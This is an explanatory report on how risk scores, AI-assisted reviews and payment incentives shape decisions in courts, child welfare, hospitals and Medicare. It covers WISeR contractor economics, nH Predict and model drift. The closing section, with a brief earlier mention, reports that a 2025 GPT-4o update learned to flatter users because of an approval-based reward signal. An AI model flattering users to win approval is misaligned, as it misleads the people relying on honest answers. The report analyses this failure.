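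Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as high risk, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of being in jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. Judges who overrode the score were also weighing how much blame a young person deserved, which the score did not measure, so their overrides were not necessarily mistakes.

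This complicates the second section's case for algorithms, where simulations suggested that better predictions could greatly reduce crime or jailing. If judges release some high-risk people on purpose, a researcher who treats every such release as a failed prediction will overestimate what better predictions can achieve. The later version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that strictly following Virginia's recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

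The score had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide. But in the courts that responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in these courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### A randomized trial of a pretrial score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A judge received the score and its recommendation in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

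The trial had to deal with selective labels. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. Let s be the share of people who would commit no new crime if released in this way. The judge either releases them, which gives a true negative (TN), or demands cash bail unnecessarily, which gives a false positive (FP). As shares of all cases, then,

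FP = s − TN

Nobody can observe s, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups. It therefore cancels out when researchers compare them:

FP(with score) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with score)

For example, if 550 of every 1,000 people are released and stay out of trouble when the judge doesn't see the score, and 540 when the judge does, the score has led to ten more unnecessary demands for bail per 1,000 people. Researchers can count false negatives directly, because these are the released people who commit new crimes.

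Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, and these were not necessarily the cases where the recommendation was wrong.

Following the score automatically would probably have been worse, because it would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail with no clear difference in the number of released people who committed new crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what a current one would do.

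These are interim results from one county. They measure only whether a decision matched a person's later behaviour, so they leave out other reasons a judge might have for setting or waiving bail.

### Child-welfare screeners

The best evidence that reviewers can spot a mistaken score comes from an accident. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, discussed earlier, gives hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the part of the score that predicts removal from home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

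After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault in its database queries caused some facts about families to appear as zeros. Workers therefore saw some incorrect scores, sometimes wrong by enough to put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They still had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

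The study treats the score that the model should have produced as the correct one. It therefore shows that workers can catch errors in the data, but not that they can tell when the model's estimate of the danger to a child is wrong even with correct data. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) cites an earlier study of a child-welfare tool whose users overrode it more often than was justified. This finding is compatible with screeners concentrating their overrides on the wrong scores, because they can still override too many right ones.

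*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in which teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, in a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They used it in at least 73% of these decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families than among the other children, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

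The teams investigated more of the children who later showed signs of harm and fewer of those in better health, rather than simply investigating more children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew attention to things it did not measure, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills think the workers may have considered how much an investigation would help a child (targeting by benefit) as well as how much danger the child was in (targeting by risk).

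The researchers could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so their comparison of it with the teams that had the tool rests on statistical assumptions, not random assignment. Their estimates suggest that these teams did better than the algorithm would have done. Black children with low scores were investigated less often when teams had the tool, without a detectable increase in harm. But these children made up only 4% of the sample, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed.

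### What experiments show on average

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and two co-authors at MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combinations tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate. We would expect this from the inequality above, since a more accurate model leaves the reviewer fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones. Tasks that involved choosing between options tended to show losses, while those that involved creating something showed gains.

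The average doesn't rule out success in a particular office. Grimon and Mills attribute their result partly to information that the workers had and the algorithm lacked. In many laboratory experiments the person and the model see the same material, which leaves the person less to add.

Language models can also mislead trained reviewers. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors with training in AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice on all six, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and knew in general that such models make mistakes.

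### When reviewers have no time

Time pressure and complex tasks can both increase over-reliance, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. In March 2023, for example, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims where the test or treatment did not match the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

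That adds up to 100 hours of work. At five minutes per file, doctors would have needed 25,000 hours to review the same claims. An insurer that saves money by denying claims has little reason to pay for the extra time.

Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting technology and not AI, covered common, low-cost procedures, and helped to pay doctors faster. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, but the patient may then have to pay for that treatment. The reporting doesn't show how many denials were wrong, and a computer may be able to tell whether two codes match. But the reporting does show that a doctor's signature was no evidence that a doctor had considered the patient's case.

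Too many alerts can make staff less responsive to warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. In an outside test, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Raji and colleagues write that the false alarms led to distrust and alert fatigue.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. An institution might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each result, and European law has had to address whether a person's involvement is enough to make a decision human.

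On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The case involved a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA for information about the score, it argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that, on that view, the rules on automated decisions would not apply to the agency, while the lender often could not explain a score it had not calculated.

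Under this test a court has to look at what reviewers do, not only at what they are allowed to do. The ruling does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An override rate near zero would be good evidence that the lender does, but a high rate would not prove careful review, since reviewers may override the wrong cases. Canada's federal rules, described in the first section, avoid some of this difficulty by covering even software that only gives an officer a score.

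In February 2025 the court went further in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that had produced the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to give them to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

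### Which review designs have evidence behind them

A common proposal is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the algorithm's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, participants who had to decide first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it relied less on wrong advice than those who were simply shown the advice with an explanation. These designs did not eliminate over-reliance, and participants liked them less.

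A 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, with 70 clinicians, tested whether clinicians do better when they give their own diagnosis before or after seeing a language model's. Those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who saw the model's first scored 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%, but neither did better than the model alone, which scored 90%. For both groups, the model also wrote a comparison of the two opinions that pointed out where they disagreed. The comparison may have mattered more than the order, although the trial did not test it separately.

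Explanations are a less dependable remedy, because a plausible one can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Accountability has more support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. They also cite research in which people were less inclined to reject an algorithm when they had some control over it.

The child-protection trial supports giving reviewers information that the model lacks and time to discuss it. The gains came mostly in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. Larger teams also seemed to reduce disparities more, but the researchers did not assign team sizes at random.

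An institution can also show the score only where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues used their trial data to look for the best rule for doing this. The rule they found gave the judge the score only for people with a warning for violence and fairly high scores on the other two risks, and withheld it in the vast majority of cases. Even this rule would have reduced wrong decisions by only about one in a hundred.

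## Incentives: who gains from a flag or a denial

A reviewer may notice a mistaken denial and still have little reason to correct it if her employer earns money when the denial stands. Payment, targets and penalties influence where an institution sets its threshold for a flag or denial and how hard it looks for its own errors.

WISeR, a pilot scheme in the American health insurance programme Medicare, is a useful case because the government publishes the formula for paying the scheme's contractors. Medicare covers people over 65 and some people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays the bills itself and doctors rarely need permission before treating someone. Since January 2026, WISeR has required doctors in six states either to seek approval before giving certain treatments or to have a contractor review the claim before Medicare pays it. These are treatments the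 government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Each state has one contractor, a technology company that uses AI to help with the reviews.

### How WISeR pays its contractors

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays a contractor nothing for approving a request. For a denial, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out four steps:

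1. CMS calculates a regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the treatment. It adjusts the figure to current local prices and leaves out the patient's own share.
2. It reduces the benchmark by a discount, the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. This removes savings that Medicare was already making.
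3. It multiplies the result by a payment rate of 25%.
4. It multiplies that by a quality adjustment of 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's quality score.

With B for the benchmark, d for the discount and q for the quality adjustment,

payment = q × 0.25 × (1 − d) × B

KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports an average price of $17,200 for a nerve-stimulator service in 2024. If that were the benchmark and the discount were 10% (an invented figure), the contractor would earn $3,870 for a denial with the highest quality score and $3,483 for one with the lowest.

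A change in prices can alter this incentive even if the model stays the same. Skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, cost an average of $21,200 per service in 2024, so a denial would have earned the contractor $4,770 on the same assumptions. In January 2026, Medicare cut its rate for most of these products to $127.28 per square centimetre, from an average of $1,470 in 2024. If the price of the whole visit fell in proportion, a denial would now earn the contractor about $410.

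### What a wrongful denial is worth

Suppose a contractor denies a treatment that Medicare should cover. Write s for the contractor's net share, 0.25 × (1 − d). The doctor or patient challenges the denial with probability a, and a challenge succeeds with probability w. The contractor keeps its payment if nobody challenges the denial or if the challenge fails, and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected payment is

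(1 − a) × qsB + a(1 − w) × qsB = qsB(1 − aw)

The contractor loses little when few people challenge its denials, even if every challenge succeeds. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* cites an analysis of insurers in general in which people appealed only 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals. At those rates, the contractor would keep about 95% of the payments for its wrongful denials.

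The rates in WISeR could be much higher. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss a resubmission with one of the contractor's clinicians. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents resubmission as a safeguard, because the contractor pays for every extra review but receives at most one payment per patient for a given treatment. A clinician must also review each denial, so denying a request costs more than letting software approve it.

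The table adds these costs to the stimulator example, with the top quality score. It uses invented figures of $50 for the clinician's review of the denial and $150 for further work if someone challenges it. The first row uses the rates for insurers in general, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Wrongful denials challenged (a) | Challenges won (w) | Expected payment | Expected review costs | Net gain |
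|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 67% | $3,689 | $61 | $3,629 |
| 50% | 80% | $2,322 | $125 | $2,197 |
| 90% | 90% | $735 | $185 | $550 |

The contractor gains in all three cases. If the treatment were instead an injection with a benchmark of $300, a wrongful denial in the middle row would bring in about $40 but cost $125 to process. The cost of resubmissions can therefore protect patients who need cheap treatments, but it does little for those who need expensive ones.

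Audits add an expected penalty, K, which is the chance that CMS finds a wrongful denial multiplied by what the contractor then loses. The net gain becomes

G = qsB(1 − aw) − C − K

where C is the expected review cost. Now suppose the contractor's model gives a probability that the treatment is unnecessary. A correct denial earns $3,820 after the clinician's review, assuming the doctor accepts it. If the contractor cares only about money, the middle row of the table leads to these thresholds.

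| Expected penalty for a wrongful denial | When denying pays |
|---|---|
| $0 | Always, even if the treatment is certainly necessary |
| $3,000 | When the treatment is at least 17% likely to be unnecessary |
| $6,000 | When the treatment is at least 50% likely to be unnecessary |

The model and its accuracy are the same in every row. If CMS audited one denial in ten, each wrongful denial it found would have to cost $60,000 to produce an expected penalty of $6,000.

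The quality adjustment alone is much weaker than that. A contractor that scores 85 or more out of 100 receives full payment, one that scores from 60 to 84 receives 95%, and one below 60 receives 90%. If a contractor earns $5 million a quarter and 500 wrongful denials push its score from 85 to 84, it loses $250,000, or $500 per denial, far less than the $2,197 each one brings in. If its score then falls from 84 to 60, it loses nothing more. CMS can also withhold payments or end the contract, and a company hoping for six years of income may fear those penalties far more than a 5% cut.

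Some of the rules on challenges also favour the contractor. A doctor can formally appeal a denied request only after providing the treatment and billing Medicare, knowing that the claim will be denied. Many will not take that risk for an expensive implant. Resubmission is safer, but it cancels the contractor's payment only if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of the first decision. Under the wording of the guide, if a doctor resubmitted after 121 days and got approval, the contractor could still keep its payment for the original denial, even though Medicare would then pay for the treatment.

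A contractor may also deny a request because of technical errors or missing documents. Such a denial may be correct under Medicare's rules even if the patient needs the treatment, so a contractor that applies the rules strictly can earn money from poor paperwork.

### Why pay by results at all?

Medicare's ordinary contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing by denying a claim or by looking harder for waste. Doctors in traditional Medicare generally earn more when they provide more treatment. Paying reviewers a share of the savings gives them a reason to question treatments that do patients no good.

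The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026), by health economists who have studied AI in such reviews, acknowledges that contractors in the experiment, called WISeR, earn more by denying more. It also points out one advantage WISeR has over Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. WISeR's contractors receive a fixed, observable percentage of the savings, so their payments cannot exceed the total savings. But the formula also counts wrongful denials as savings.

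CMS shares the financial interest in denials. In the stimulator example, it would pay the contractor $3,870 and keep the other $13,330 of the benchmark. CMS is also responsible for auditing the contractors for wrongful denials, and it saves money when it misses them. The UK tax authority, HMRC, faced similar pressure from the savings target for its child benefit checks. Neither agency's staff keep the money, and CMS has to answer to Congress and the courts. Still, CMS's savings figure leaves out the extra staff hospitals hire to handle requests and the days patients spend in pain while they wait.

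### WISeR's first year

CMS was warning contractors within weeks of the launch. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

| Contractor | State | What CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
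| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the required three |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | An online portal that still did not work after a month's extension |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late, compressed start and technical problems that it said had not affected clinical reviews. Three of the four letters concern delays and missing paperwork, which a rushed launch could cause even without a financial incentive. The fourth, to Virtix, concerns the denials themselves.

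*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces about 1,000 pages of other records that EFF obtained. According to EFF, two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more requests than it approved.

In Texas, the contractor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). If both figures cover the same requests, physicians reversed about 58% of the initial refusals, and 16% of all requests remained unapproved. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026). The contractor's higher rate could be correct, because CMS chose treatments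 for WISeR that it believed doctors often overused.

The evidence of delay is clearer. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. A hospital association ran the survey, and its members bear the cost of the new paperwork. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. He learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and had to return about a month later.

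The best measurement so far is Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett's study in the medical journal JAMA, published in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over WISeR's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes.

| Treatments | WISeR states | Other states |
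|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

The last row is a check on the method. If doctors in the six states had been cutting back for some other reason, use of the treatments in that row would probably have fallen sharply too, but the change was not statistically significant. The comparison is good evidence that the approval requirement reduced use of the listed treatments. The records include patients outside Medicare, so use may have fallen more among those subject to WISeR.

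Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. The fall of a fifth may have eliminated only useless injections, or it may have included many that would have relieved severe pain. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting approval, in which case the contractor made no decision and earned nothing. Neither the denial counts nor the letters to contractors establish that anyone lost necessary care. To find out, independent specialists would have to review a random sample of denied requests, and someone would have to follow patients whose doctors never applied.

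The published figures are not enough to estimate a and w for wrongful denials either. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene of Washington State (2026) asked CMS for approval, denial and appeal rates in each state. These rates would help, but they would not separate wrongful denials from correct ones.

The main official finding against WISeR is that it was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached that conclusion in May. It also found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO did not examine whether the companies' decisions were medically right. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme.

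Congress could still end WISeR by barring federal funding for it. A House committee approved such a ban in June, but the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the programme running. That law expires on 11 December 2026. A proposal dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027. Bettelheim and Owens reported the same day in *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (2026) that Congress had not yet passed the package and could still narrow its health provisions. The Democrats, who led the attempt to repeal WISeR, take control of both chambers on 3 January.

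### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member. The insurer keeps what it doesn't spend, although it must spend at least 85% of its revenue on care and quality improvement. Within that limit, the insurer can gain the full cost of the care it denies, compared with less than a quarter in the WISeR example.

UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which developed a tool called nH Predict. For each patient leaving hospital, the tool uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing facility or at home. In November 2023, the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and cut off care that patients still needed.

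The complaint alleges an error rate of 90%, because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Of 1,000 people refused care, two would appeal and usually both would win. We can infer almost nothing about the other 998 from those two, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. If both figures are right, though, appeals would cost the insurer only about 0.2% of what it saved through denials, so it would have little financial reason to avoid mistakes.

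The 0.2% figure may be too low for Medicare Advantage. In an earlier analysis of 2023 requests for advance approval, KFF found that people appealed about 12% of denials and at least partly won about 82% of those appeals. Even at those rates, about 90% of denials would stand.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and doctors what care a patient may need.

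In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, still described insurers as facing class actions over AI-assisted denials.

Outside the lawsuit, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the rise or that the extra denials were wrong. Earlier in 2024, CMS had told insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but could not end a patient's care on the prediction alone.

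### Targets and blame for front-line staff

The news organisation STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth's managers had set staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict estimated, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even as an average across many patients, the target would leave case managers little room to act on what they learned from seeing a patient. The lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates.

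A target like this also makes the model look more accurate, because staff have to end stays close to the day it predicted. A patient who went home too early would count as a success unless someone checked whether she returned to hospital.

Blame can shift a threshold without a formal target. In the benefits agency example, with costs of $1,500 for a mistaken suspension and $3,000 for a missed ineligible claim, the right threshold for suspending a payment was 33%. Suppose a caseworker's manager holds her responsible for every ineligible claim she lets through, but hears about only one in twenty of her mistaken suspensions. For her, a mistaken suspension effectively costs $75, and her own threshold is

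75 / (75 + 3,000) ≈ 2.4%

The caseworker would suspend payments to families whose claims are almost certainly valid, even if she were honest and had an accurate score. In Albright's explanation, Kentucky's judges had the opposite incentive, because a recommendation to release someone protected them from blame if the decision went wrong. To bring the caseworker's threshold closer to 33%, the agency could check a random sample of her suspensions and hold her equally responsible for the mistakes it finds.

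### How people adapt to a scoring rule

People whose cases an institution scores also have incentives, as do the doctors and advisers who apply on their behalf. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law also applies to AI companies' own targets. In a 2025 update, OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval, and its chatbot began to flatter them as a result.

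*Strategic Classification* (2016), by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and three co-authors, models the idea as a two-move game. In its introductory example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

In the game, the institution first announces a rule f, where f(y) = 1 means that it accepts someone with features y, and 0 that it does not. A person with true features x can then present features y at a cost of c(x, y). In slightly simplified notation, if being accepted is worth V, the person presents

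Δ(x) = the y that maximises V × f(y) − c(x, y)

The institution wants to accept people whose true label h(x) is 1. Knowing how they will respond, it should choose the rule that maximises

P[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

An ordinary classifier instead maximises P[f(x) = h(x)], which assumes that people will go on presenting their true features after they learn the rule.

Suppose an insurer scores requests for a treatment from 1 to 10 by how severe the patient's condition looks in the notes. It receives 100 requests at each level, and patients at level 6 or above need the treatment. A clinic can make a condition look one point worse by spending $100 on extra tests and paperwork. Approval is worth $300 to the clinic, so it will raise a score by as many as three points if that is enough to get approval.

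| Threshold | What clinics do | Wrongly approved | Wrongly denied | Spent on extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Report true scores | 300 fewer than in the next row, i.e. none | None | $0 |
| 6 | Add points when it pays | 300 | None | $60,000 |
| 9 | Add points when it pays | None | None | $60,000 |
| 9 | Report true scores | None | 300 | $0 |

Raising the threshold to 9 makes every decision correct again, but only if clinics exaggerate. The $60,000 now goes toward making patients who need the treatment look sicker than they are, and an honest clinic's patients at levels 6 to 8 are denied it. The insurer's accuracy figure would be 100% and would reflect neither the spending nor the denials.

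The higher threshold also fails if some clinics can add points more cheaply than others. A large hospital with good software might pay $50 a point and add up to six, enough to get a patient at level 3 approved. A small practice that pays $150 a point could add only two, so its patients at level 6 would be refused. Using more general models, later researchers showed that guarding against gaming can burden people who deserve acceptance, and that groups with higher costs can lose the most.

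Hardt and his co-authors found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule for certain kinds of cost, but proved that the problem is computationally hard in general. Their method also requires the institution to know what it costs people to change their features. Institutions often keep the rule secret instead. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but also stops honest people from correcting mistakes, as the Dutch parents discovered when officials would not tell them which information was missing.

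Institutions want some adaptation. An insurer's rule that patients must try physiotherapy before an injection improves care if more of them do so and recover, but not if doctors merely learn to write "physiotherapy unsuccessful" in the notes. The effect that Neprash and Barnett measured faded between WISeR's first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned to document genuine need, or to exaggerate it, or the contractors may have worked through their early problems.

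WISeR also offers doctors a reward that they could game. From July 2026, contractors could exempt providers who had made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. A clinic whose requests succeed 80% of the time, independently of each other, has about a 38% chance of getting nine or more approvals out of ten. It could improve its odds by first submitting requests for the patients with the clearest need. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the contractor can ask for records from no more than ten cases to check whether the clinic still qualifies.

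## Drift: how a system changes after it is deployed

Drift is a change after deployment in the cases a system handles, in the link between cases and outcomes, in the model, or in the procedure around it. For example, when clinics learn what an insurer wants to read in a patient's notes, the insurer's model receives different data, even if the insurer changes nothing. Institutions do most of their testing before launch, so after drift their test results may no longer apply to the system in use.

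Write X for the facts about a case and Y for its outcome. The cases that reach an institution follow

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

where P(X) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(Y | X) how likely each outcome is for a given kind of case. Either can change while the other stays the same.

| What changes | Definition | Example from a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | P(X) changes | A recession brings in more claimants with irregular earnings |
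| The link to outcomes | P(Y \| X) changes | A new savings limit makes some claimants ineligible who qualified last year |
| The model | The same X now gets a different score | The supplier installs an update |
| The procedure | The rules, staff, deadlines or tools around the model change | The agency gives claimants two weeks to answer a letter instead of four |

### More alerts from the same model

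A change in the mix of cases can lower a system's accuracy even if the model works as well as before on each kind of case. Suppose the benefits agency's system wrongly flags 3% of valid claims from people with steady earnings and 15% from people with irregular earnings. If a sixth of the valid claims come from people with irregular earnings, the overall rate is 5%, which gives the 4,900 mistaken flags of the running example. If a recession doubles their share to a third, the rate rises to 7% and the number of mistaken flags to 6,860.

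Hospitals went through a sudden change of this kind in early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning system mentioned earlier for its false alarms. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after.

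Part of the increase in alerts per patient came from a fall in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day would have equalled 14% of the smaller total. The actual number rose to 1,363 a day, so the remaining and new patients must have had higher scores.

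The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were right. Many of the extra patients may have been in danger, but hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, which may not have suited COVID-19. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

### A different hospital, a different link

The link between data and outcome can vary between places as well as over time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan from before the pandemic. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. It set off alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

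The disagreement with Epic was partly about how to define sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers objected to Epic's relying on billing codes alone. If two hospitals define the outcome Y differently, P(Y | X) differs between them even when their patients are identical. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An order usually means a doctor already suspects an infection, and how strongly it points to sepsis depends on the hospital's prescribing habits.

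The model may never have worked well at Michigan, so the test there does not show that it got worse over time. Other hospitals had very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. That version did better than the first at all four, but the score threshold that caught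 60% of sepsis cases varied widely among them.

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | AUC | Precision at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more patients than it expected. False alarms also remain a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, 95 health-care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Training on local records fits the model to a hospital's past, so this training offers little protection against another sudden change like COVID-19 until someone retrains the model.

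### An update that users liked

Updates change the model itself, often to improve it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

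After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

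A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can do harm if it gets too much weight. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

and the two signals rate an honest and a flattering answer as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward at w = 0.1 | Reward at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

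Once the approval signal has more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much the approval signal contributed.

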